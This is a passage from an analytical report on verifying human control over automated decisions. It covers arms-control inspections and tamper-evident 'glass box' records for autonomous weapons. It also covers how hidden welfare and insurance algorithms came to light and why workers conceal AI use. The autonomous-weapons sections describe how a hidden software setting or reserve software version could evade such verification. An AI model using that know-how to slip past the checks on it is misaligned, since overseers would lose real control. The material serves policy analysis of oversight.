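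American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Their conclusion was a false alarm, in the sense used for the insurers. The suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years after the 1991 war, until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

Between the world wars, governments found it easier to limit navies than air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in view of spies and reporters, so the great powers capped their largest warships without inspections. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain resisted inspections, and the minister in charge of its navy worried that they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few military supplies Britain had.

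Better inspection methods can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, American negotiators wanted to ban intermediate-range missiles. These moved on launchers and could evade satellites, so the negotiators proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such visits to their own plants either. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. For one missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing how the permitted missiles worked.

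There are only a few of these cases, although their arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They show that governments worried about the trade-off, but not that it decided every outcome. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, so the change of leader may have mattered as much as the new procedures. Vaynman's later book argues that leadership transitions can themselves make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

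### When the permitted use looks like the forbidden one

Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements fail. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the outcome depends on two properties of the technology. If outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian use, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also widely used in the armed forces and the civilian economy, close inspection will reveal many unrelated secrets.

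Inspectors can quickly tell a missile silo from a grain silo. Uranium enrichment plants are harder to judge because they can supply reactors or bombs, but they are large and few, so inspectors can monitor them without inspecting the rest of the economy. Promises are hardest to check when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. Biology comes close to meeting both conditions, and software comes even closer.

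The same autonomous weapon can be capable of both permitted and forbidden uses. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, consider a drone that finds, identifies and ranks targets by itself, then waits for a human to give the go-ahead. Removing the wait could be as simple as changing a software setting, and the drone would look the same both in satellite images and up close. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no such option, and expect states to find the attempt far too intrusive.

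A ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be much easier to check, because most of them have no room for a crew. Inspectors could check for a cockpit instead of trying to establish whether a human made a decision, which nobody can see. But the ban would also take away weapons that around 40 countries already have, according to Altmann (2024), *Verification Is Possible*.

Detection is only one condition for a lasting ban. States also have to want the ban, which is more likely if the weapon seems cruel or dangerous and adds little military power. The ban should be clear about what it allows and forbids, and governments must be able to make their own forces respect it. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree. Where enough of these conditions hold, states may keep a ban that nobody inspects, because g, in the insurers' notation, is so small that q hardly matters. Gubrud and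 Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, although neither has any compliance measures.

Autonomous weapons meet few of these conditions. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that they can keep fighting where the signal to an operator fails, that they may ease shortages of soldiers, and that cheap ones are expendable. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear. Gubrud and Altmann criticise an American military directive under which a human operator must "select" the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive did not specify whether the operator had to pick out each target with a cursor or could just say "Go" to a whole group.

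### A sealed record of who gave the order

Since inspectors cannot rule out a hidden setting, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a person ordered a particular attack. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator's console records what the operator sees, the commands it receives, and a video of the operator's hands. Physical keys identify the operator and the responsible commander.
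2. When the operator orders an attack, a device on the console stores the time and a "hash" of the record, a short code calculated from the whole file. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
3. A second glass box, on the weapon, receives the code and separately notes when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors periodically collect the codes and times, while the state keeps the records themselves.
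5. If an attack looks suspicious, the inspectors' organisation asks the state for that record and calculates the hash again.

Changing even one bit of the record produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered record matches is about one in 10⁷⁷. If the weapon fired before the order, or without one, it probably acted autonomously.

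The scheme is a clever answer to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off because, like the sensor at the missile factory, it reveals little to inspectors beyond what they need to know. A spy who stole all the codes would learn nothing useful. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that such records, combined with routine inspections and national intelligence, should be enough to deter cheating.

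That seems too hopeful. The records cover only weapons that a state has registered, and an army could keep another version of the software ready for the first day of a war, when it would gain most from using it and have least reason to fear a treaty organisation. Gubrud and Altmann expect that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which would be hard to conceal. This argument was more persuasive in 2013. Armies now use AI in choosing targets on the battlefield, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots points out in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). They can therefore do much of the testing openly, with a human still giving the final order.

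Another weakness of the proposed treaty is that a drone would have to hold fire when it cannot receive an order, yet one of the main reasons to want autonomy is that it lets drones keep fighting without a signal. Gubrud and Altmann would also exempt some defences against incoming missiles, because people react too slowly to operate them. As weapons get faster, more systems could qualify for that exemption.

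Inspectors would also need grounds to ask for a record. Someone would have to connect an attack with a particular drone and suspect that no human ordered it, but the wreckage looks the same whether or not a human did. If the state then refuses to produce the record, it may be hiding a breach or, like Iraq, protecting something else.

Even a complete and genuine record shows only that somebody gave an order. An operator who approves every target the software suggests would still have flawless records. The time between the target's appearance and the order might reveal that he isn't reviewing the targets, as the speed of the denials did at Cigna. Insurers could keep similar logs. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a commander might not use that information, just as a doctor might not use a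 file that is fully available on screen.

### What governments have promised so far

No treaty yet requires such records. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon use*. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) notes that France and Britain have issued similar statements, and urges the United States and China to work out how to verify theirs.

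It is hard to see how either country could check the other's pledge, because inspectors would have to examine the systems that carry launch orders, which are among each country's most closely guarded secrets. The pledge may hold anyway, since neither government has an obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war. Software that advises a president who has only minutes to decide would be a harder case, because it could shape the decision without breaking the pledge.

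Two years later, President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then described a broader agreement in a television interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but later spoke only of "major" military operations. A drone that picked its own target in a skirmish would violate the first version but probably not the second.

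Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Until the two governments agree on wording, nobody can say what would count as a breach.

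The day after Bessent's interview, as United Nations talks in Geneva ended, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to spend two years "elaborating" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", and all must consent to any decision. Most countries favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia are reluctant to accept one. A Russian diplomat had told an earlier UN debate that while many delegations put human control first, Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

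The conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that the talks should work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation. If states may keep drones that must wait for a human order, the negotiators will need a way to tell whether a drone waited for that order before acting.

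## How did hidden decision systems in welfare and insurance come to light?

People who lose a welfare payment or an insurance claim can appeal, complain to a politician or sue. In the past decade, they have helped expose several automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or largely determines decisions about people. The term covers simple rules as well as machine learning, and simple rules were behind most of the best-known scandals.

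Few of the agencies involved had promised that a person would decide. The cases still show how outsiders learn that software is making decisions, which is useful even where no norm required a person to decide.

### Debts without a caseworker

Australia's Robodebt scheme checked the income that welfare recipients reported each fortnight against tax office records of their yearly earnings. The government divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Her truthful reports of no income would look false, and the government would treat her as owing money unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

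The government announced the scheme in its 2015 budget as a way to recover overpayments, but did not explain the averaging. Staff had been checking about 20,000 discrepancies a year. After the process became largely automatic in the second half of 2016, the government sent about 20,000 letters a week. By Christmas, recipients were comparing their letters on social media and journalists were describing the method.

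Establishing that the debts had no legal basis took three more years. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that the department could not prove a debt by averaging. The tribunal did not publish such rulings and the government did not appeal, so other recipients never heard of his. The government did not concede the point until November 2019, in a Federal Court case that a legal aid service had brought for a recipient, Deanna Amato. A judge later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

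In October 2013, Michigan began using MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment insurance. The state presented it as a modern replacement for an ageing computer system. When an employer's records disagreed with a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer used. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back, added a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

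Many people learned they had been accused of fraud only when money went missing. Their lawyers saw that the notices gave no real reasons, and in April 2015, a year and a half after MiDAS began, some of the accused sued in federal court. Local journalists investigated that summer, and the state soon stopped issuing fraud findings that no employee had checked.

A state review of 22,427 such findings concluded that 93% were wrong. A wider review in 2017 found that 85% of the about 40,000 findings made by software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which employees had played some part. The employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference does not measure the effect of human review, but many people were falsely accused even when an employee was involved.

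Neither system was AI. A clerk with a calculator could have done Robodebt's sum, and MiDAS applied fixed rules to mismatched records.

### The nurse who could no longer decide

In Arkansas, the people affected could see that the decision had passed from a person to a formula. The state pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to set their weekly hours of care. From January 2016, the nurse entered her observations into a program, which assigned each person to a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. When clients asked why, nurses told them that the computer had decided.

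Legal Aid of Arkansas received a run of similar calls and sued within the year. In court, its lawyers found errors that the state had missed, including in how the program handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. In 2018 a state judge struck down the new method because the state had not explained it properly when it invited public comments.

This is the clearest case in which ordinary people saw the delegation directly, because the same nurse who had once made the decision could now only pass on a number. Even so, clients asked about it because they had lost hours. Someone whose hours had gone up had little reason to wonder how the nurse arrived at them.

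### A Dutch scandal and a Dutch lawsuit

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The officials were not told why a file had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

Parents under suspicion often had to repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The public knew of a strict campaign against fraud but not of the model. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on the treatment of more than 200 families who had used one childcare agency. A lawyer for the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pursuing the case. In 2020 the data protection authority described the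 model's use of nationality, and in January 2021 the government resigned.

The harm became public about four years after the model started, and the model's role became public after about seven. It is hard to say how much of the harm the model caused, because officials chose some groups of parents for investigation themselves, and the demand for full repayment came from how officials and courts read the law. The tax authority could have ruined many of the same families even if it had picked every file by hand.

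Campaigners did not have to discover SyRI, another Dutch system, because Parliament had authorised it by law, with detailed rules following in 2014. It combined government records to flag people for investigation for benefit or tax fraud. Campaigners sued in 2018, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life.

The campaigners did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anybody. The government refused to reveal the risk model and denied that it used the kind of self-learning methods the campaigners feared. The court said it could not check this denial, and counted the secrecy against the law behind SyRI. Knowing that the system existed was enough for the campaigners to challenge it, even though the judges never learned how it worked.

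### Insurers whose customers expected a doctor

Cigna and UnitedHealth come closer to breaking a restraint norm, because their customers had reason to expect that doctors would decide. Reporters used internal spreadsheets and help from former employees to expose PXDX, the matching rule behind Cigna's 1.2-second denials. Cigna disputes their account, and the resulting lawsuit has not reached trial.

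The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The company says it began using the program on 1 July 2019. Meanwhile, customers' plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026).

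In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth was using the program to cut off care for older patients. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT cited internal documents that set a target for clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected. If the target applied to each patient, employees had almost no room to disagree with the program, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to an average over many patients, they could still have departed from the projection in individual cases.

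The company denies the central claim. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that owns the program's developer, told Becker's that the program is a guide to the help a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth on 14 November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of their claims but let them argue that the company had broken its contracts, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. UnitedHealth then asked the court to begin with only the question of whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" for the patients named in the suit. The court refused to split the case, so that question,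 the most important one for this report, is still unanswered.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over several kinds of evidence that no outsider could otherwise get:

- documents on whether its designers meant the program to replace doctors' decisions
- performance and pay records for the staff who recommend when care should end
- the files of the company's internal AI review board
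- projected savings from buying the program's developer.

The plaintiffs will not see the source code, data or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because the judge found them irrelevant to a claim for breach of contract. That seems reasonable, since the staff records may show whether anyone felt free to ignore the program's number, while the code would show how the program reaches it.

The plaintiffs also argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that customers overpaid for their insurance, because they would not have paid as much had they known that a program would replace the promised review. On this theory, even a customer whose claims were all decided correctly has a complaint, because delegating the review made the policy worth less.

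UnitedHealth has raised the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which can bar lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that they would now need to find out what the company had told regulators, and cited a case in which the defence failed because the insurer had not disclosed the practice. On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the new defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. Nearly three years after the suit began, no court had ruled on who made the decisions.

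### Systems that were never secret

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant was digital from its launch in May 2020. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with no income and no other grant. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that rules from April 2022 made applications online-only and often treated the software's decision as final. The software checked bank accounts and government databases, and any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for someone else.

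The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The new rules also lowered the income limit, so the automatic checks may not explain the whole drop. A think tank, the Institute for Economic Justice, went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court struck down the rules that authorised the checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 25 August 2026.

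The regulations described the automation, so nobody had to uncover it. Showing how it affected people took years, and the best evidence was the number of poor people who no longer received the grant.

The American government was equally open about WISeR, the Medicare trial that uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. It announced the programme on 27 June 2025, according to CEPR's *Denying Coverage with AI*, and launched it in six states in January 2026. Six private companies assess the requests. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports that Medicare has said licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay.

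The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wanted to see the basis for that assurance. On 29 January 2026 it filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records (EFF, 2026). It had received nothing by late March, so it sued. It published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of more than 800 further pages on 27 October.

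The records contain a lot about delays. Companies were supposed to answer requests within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. EFF reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that Medicare officials challenged four of the six companies in letters sent between January and March 2026. They told Genzeon that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, and questioned Virtix about its "denial patterns" and about blank or incomplete letters. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

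The payment terms give the companies a motive to refuse. According to EFF, a company can receive up to 20% of the savings associated with a denial, but loses the payment if the patient wins an appeal. Poor quality scores cut the payment by only 5–10%. If a company refuses a $5,000 procedure and the refusal stands, it could earn up to $1,000, or up to $900 with the worst scores. In the insurers' notation, these terms raise g for anything that produces refusals cheaply, including a clinician who signs without reading.

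The records do not show whether clinicians do that. In its October analysis, EFF doubted that they have enough time and authority to overrule the software. EFF's list of released records includes contracts, status reports, complaints and 66 companies' applications to take part, yet EFF still considered the AI systems largely unknown after the September release. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. That finding concerns private firms taking over decisions from the government, and would be just as true if the firms used only doctors and no AI.

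*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* study of WISeR's first six months. Use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services by about 20%, while use of other care did not change significantly. These results also can't show whether doctors or software made the decisions, because they could have come from careful doctors or from software whose decisions a doctor signed.

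### How long exposure took

The table shows the time from the start of each system to the first public account of how it was deciding cases. For the Dutch model, the first figure is the time until the harm became public, and the second is the time until the model did.

| System | Type | Start | Exposure | Delay | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | 2016 (automated version) | Late 2016 | About 6 months | Recipients compared letters |
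| Arkansas home care | Formula | January 2016 | 2016 | Under 1 year | Cuts in hours; nurses' answers |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | October 2013 | 2015 | About 1.5 years | False accusations; a lawsuit |
| nH Predict | Predictive program | July 2019 | 2023 | About 4 years | Internal documents |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Machine learning | 2013 | 2017 and 2020 | About 4 and 7 years | Parents' complaints; official inquiries |
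| PXDX | Matching rule | By early 2013 | March 2023 | Over 10 years | Internal documents; former staff |
| SyRI | Undisclosed | 2014 | 2014 | None | The law itself |
| South African grant | Database checks | 2020 | 2020 | None | Public launch; later regulations |
| WISeR | AI, details unknown | January 2026 | June 2025 | None | Official announcement |

In the three cases that came to light fastest, the people affected could tell from the decision alone that something had gone wrong. An Australian knew what she had earned, a Michigan claimant knew that he had not lied, and Tammy Dobbs knew how much help she needed. A patient who reads that a blood test was not medically necessary usually can't tell from that alone that something has gone wrong.

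Scale also helped, at least in Australia, where the government sent 20,000 letters a week and recipients could easily find others with similarly implausible debts. Stigler's arithmetic applies to these letters, but not to Cigna's denial letters, because each recipient in Australia could see that something was wrong.

Six exposed systems are too few to prove any of this, and the start dates are rough. But the two insurers' systems took about four years and over ten years to come to light. With delays that long, the risk of exposure does little to deter anyone who stands to gain more than a small amount.

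### What the channels detected

In Australia, Michigan, Arkansas and the Netherlands, clusters of complaints were the first sign of a problem. Outsiders could see from them that many people had suffered in the same way, but seldom why. A Dutch parent knew that the tax authority wanted €30,000 back, but she could not have known that a model had scored her application.

Lawsuits revealed more, because a court can order an agency to answer questions. The Arkansas case exposed programming errors, and the UnitedHealth case may yet show what happened to employees who disagreed with nH Predict's predictions. However, people have usually sued only after a loss. The SyRI case is the exception, and it was possible only because the legislation was public.

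Auditors, ombudsmen and regulators mostly stepped in after people had complained, and none of them found a system through routine inspection before people were hurt. The Dutch ombudsman acted on complaints in 2017. The Australian ombudsman reported in April of that year, months after Robodebt had become a national story. These officials had powers that reporters lacked, and the Dutch data protection authority used them to establish how the model treated nationality.

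The most direct evidence of delegation came from leaked files and former employees. Cigna's spreadsheets showed how fast doctors were signing denials, and UnitedHealth's documents showed a target tied to the program's forecast, neither of which a patient could have supplied. Time per case was such strong evidence at Cigna that regulators might want to collect it routinely, though a company that knew it was being timed could slow its doctors down without making them read the claims.

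Insiders often knew about problems long before the public did. Sandra Palmen, a tax authority lawyer, warned her managers in March 2017 that the authority had treated the Dutch parents wrongly. Parliament saw her memo only in October 2020. Her memo and the Australian legal advice of 2014 suggest that someone inside usually notices the problem, and that the delay in making it public arises after that.

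Public records requests can reveal a decision system without a victim or a leaker. Before WISeR, the Electronic Privacy Information Center had spent over two years gathering American states' AI contracts through such requests and public contract databases, as its report *Outsourced & Automated* (2023) describes. This method finds harmless systems as well as harmful ones. But a contract proves only that an agency bought software, and private insurers have no duty to answer records requests.

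Harm to individuals prompted the inquiry into at least four of the six exposed systems, and it gave reporters a story in the other two cases. Some of the scandals led to new disclosure laws, which are meant to reveal a system before it hurts anyone.

### The systems that left no scandal

These cases can't be used to estimate q, the chance that hidden delegation comes to light, because they include only systems that were discovered. A hidden system that makes accurate decisions, or whose mistakes favour the people it assesses, gives nobody a reason to complain, sue or leak.

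Known scandals don't show what share of hidden systems people detected, because there is no count of the systems they missed. Suppose six harmful systems in these countries became scandals. If there were 20 hidden systems, 10 harmful and 10 harmless, the detection rate would be 30%. If there were 10 harmful systems and 990 harmless ones, the rate would be 0.6%, but the public record would look the same.

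WISeR's records include an example of automation that no patient would have reported. EFF found that about a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told Medicare that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Approving every request takes no human judgement, and it broke no rule because Medicare requires a clinician only for refusals. Patients with an approval had nothing to appeal, and the complaints from Ohio's doctors were about waiting.

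The delays in the table have the same problem. A system that started in 2019 and stays hidden for ten years cannot appear in any such table before 2029. Systems that came to light quickly are therefore overrepresented, and others may never come to light, so the typical delay among all hidden systems is probably longer than the table suggests.

Error rates also need careful interpretation. The first review of MiDAS found that it was wrong in 93% of the cases examined, but a system that was wrong in 3% of cases might never have been reviewed. In September 2026, social media posts presented the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate as breaking news. Potter (2026) responded in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the lawsuit was nearly three years old. The complaint bases its figure on denials that were reversed after patients appealed,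 and it also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If patients appeal 0.2% of denials and win 90% of those appeals, the appeals show that 0.18% of all denials were wrong but provide almost no evidence about the 99.8% that were not appealed.

Estimating a detection rate would require a sample that does not depend on complaints. A regulator could pick insurers and agencies at random, establish how each had made its decisions, and count how many of the hidden systems outsiders had already noticed. EPIC's collection of contracts comes closest to such a sample, but it covers only governments and does not show whether officials thought about the answers the software gave them.

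## Does disapproval of AI use drive it out of sight?

The simplest way to learn whether a doctor thought about the software's answers is to ask her. Whether she answers honestly depends partly on what would happen to her if she admitted she hadn't. The more strongly people disapprove of delegation, the worse the consequences of admitting it, so a norm against delegation might lead people to hide the breaches it should prevent.

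Suppose delegating saves the doctor effort worth b. If she admits it, she loses s in trust and standing. If she hides it, she has a probability p of being exposed and losing x. She gets 0 if she decides for herself, b − s if she delegates openly, and b − px on average if she delegates secretly. When nobody minds, s and x are both 0 and she has no reason to hide anything. Now suppose b = 1 and disapproval raises s to 2 and x to 4. Delegating openly would leave her worse off by 1, so she stops. But if the chance of exposure is 10%, delegating secretly still gains her 0.6. Deciding for herself becomes the better choice only when that chance exceeds 25%. A stronger norm can therefore end delegation if exposure is likely enough, but otherwise it may only lead her to hide it.

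### What an admission costs

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants in all. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

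Trust fell even when the disclosure said that a person had reviewed the AI's output. A doctor who checks every recommendation may therefore lose trust by mentioning the software, just as a doctor who checks nothing would. Both have a reason to keep quiet, so patients can't tell from their silence which one delegated the decision.

The largest losses came when someone else revealed the AI use. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that being upfront may be the better policy. Whether it is depends on the chance of exposure. If getting caught does twice as much damage as confessing, someone who has already used AI is better off hiding it when the chance of exposure is below one half.

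*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments, with 4,439 participants, on how people judge workers who use AI. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the designs. In one, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those with the AI tool expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to mention using it. When 1,215 other people rated fictional employees, they did judge those who had help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who had help from a colleague or no help.

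In another of the experiments, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers whose pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users. All these judgements were first impressions of strangers, and Reif has said that the penalty might be weaker between people who know each other.

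Two other studies kept the work identical. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, found that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed the engineer had written the code with AI. In 2026 the software company Atlassian showed 961 American office workers the same email, with or without a note that AI had helped to write it. The note made them 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the author for a prominent project.

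Most of this evidence concerns help with writing, coding or design. Grading comes closest to handing a decision to AI, because a grade is a decision about a student. The penalty for using AI also varies with the task. University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people who used AI for personal messages were judged harshly, even if they were honest about it, while those who used it for code or schedules were criticised much less. A doctor who admitted that AI decided her cases would probably be judged more harshly than one who admitted that it tidied her letters, but these experiments don't measure the difference.

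### How much use stays hidden

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Of the employees who used AI, 57% had at some point hidden it or presented its work as their own. Two thirds had relied on its output without evaluating it, including 24% who had done so only rarely. Relying on unchecked output is closer to delegating a decision than hiding help with writing is, but neither figure measures how many people hid a decision made by AI.

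Survey results from 2026 vary widely. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten British workers told Deloitte they had used an AI tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that 66% of office professionals surveyed by the software company PagerDuty had used tools they thought their employer did not permit. But about three quarters of the 1,006 American office workers in Atlassian's survey were open about their AI use with managers and peers.

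The surveys asked different questions, which explains some of the spread in their results. Someone who usually mentions using AI but once kept quiet would count as open in Atlassian's survey and as a concealer in the Melbourne one. Most of Atlassian's respondents were open about using AI even though its experiment found a large penalty for saying so, which suggests that a penalty doesn't always lead to secrecy.

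People report more misconduct by others than by themselves. In the Melbourne survey, 47% admitted using AI in ways that others might consider inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of colleagues doing so. Many people can notice the same offender, so this gap could arise even if everyone answered honestly. If only 10% of workers misused AI and each worker knew how ten colleagues used it, about 65% would know of at least one case.

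Workers hide AI use out of fear as well as shame. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports from the Deloitte survey that many workers kept quiet because they worried that managers would think AI could do their jobs. That fear should be strongest among people who have handed over the most. *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI* (Caldwell, 2026) cites a weaker but more relevant poll, which asked 1,000 American employees about whole tasks. Among those already anxious about layoffs, 62.8% had never told their manager that AI was doing the work.

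### Companies that can't see their own breaches

Even if an insurer banned delegation and removed the software from its claims system, a doctor could still paste a patient's file into a chatbot on her phone, and the insurer's records would contain no trace of it. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI for work used free public tools, while 42% used tools from their employer.

The insurer could then assure a regulator, honestly but wrongly, that its doctors make every decision. In the models in earlier sections, each insurer is a single player that knows its own conduct. In practice, the insurer has the same trouble observing its doctors as the regulator has observing the insurer. A fine gives the insurer a reason to look harder, but the insurer still needs a way to find the doctors who delegate to AI.

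Managers may not set an example of openness about AI use. Fortune (2025) reported a survey by the software company WalkMe in which 48.8% of employees and 53.4% of top executives said they concealed their AI use.

In the Melbourne survey, 67% of AI users whose employers had banned generative AI reported breaches such as uploading company information to public tools, against 33% of those whose employers had no policy. On this basis, the report suggests that outright bans may be ineffective. But the higher rate doesn't show that bans fail or make matters worse, because the figures leave out workers who obey a ban on all AI. Those who use a chatbot despite the ban are already breaking the rule. A ban could therefore have stopped nine workers in ten from using AI and still produced the same figure.

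### Mistakes that give lawyers away

Some lawyers have accidentally revealed that they used AI without checking its output. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and a chatbot can invent a decision, complete with names and quotations. Anyone can look up a citation, and the opposing lawyer has a good reason to. If the case does not exist, the lawyer who signed the filing cannot have read it. An invented citation is therefore unusually good evidence that human judgement was missing, which is normally the hardest thing for outsiders to establish.

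In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers relied on at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, records that the lawyers first stood by the citations and submitted copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they had kept defending the citations, so here too hiding the error led to a heavier penalty than admitting it early would have.

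Invented citations can expose officials as well. *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia appeals court that vacated an order because the judge had sided with a party whose citations AI seemed to have invented. The case shows that nobody had checked the citations properly, but not that the judge used AI. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. According to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post that quotes the report, the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

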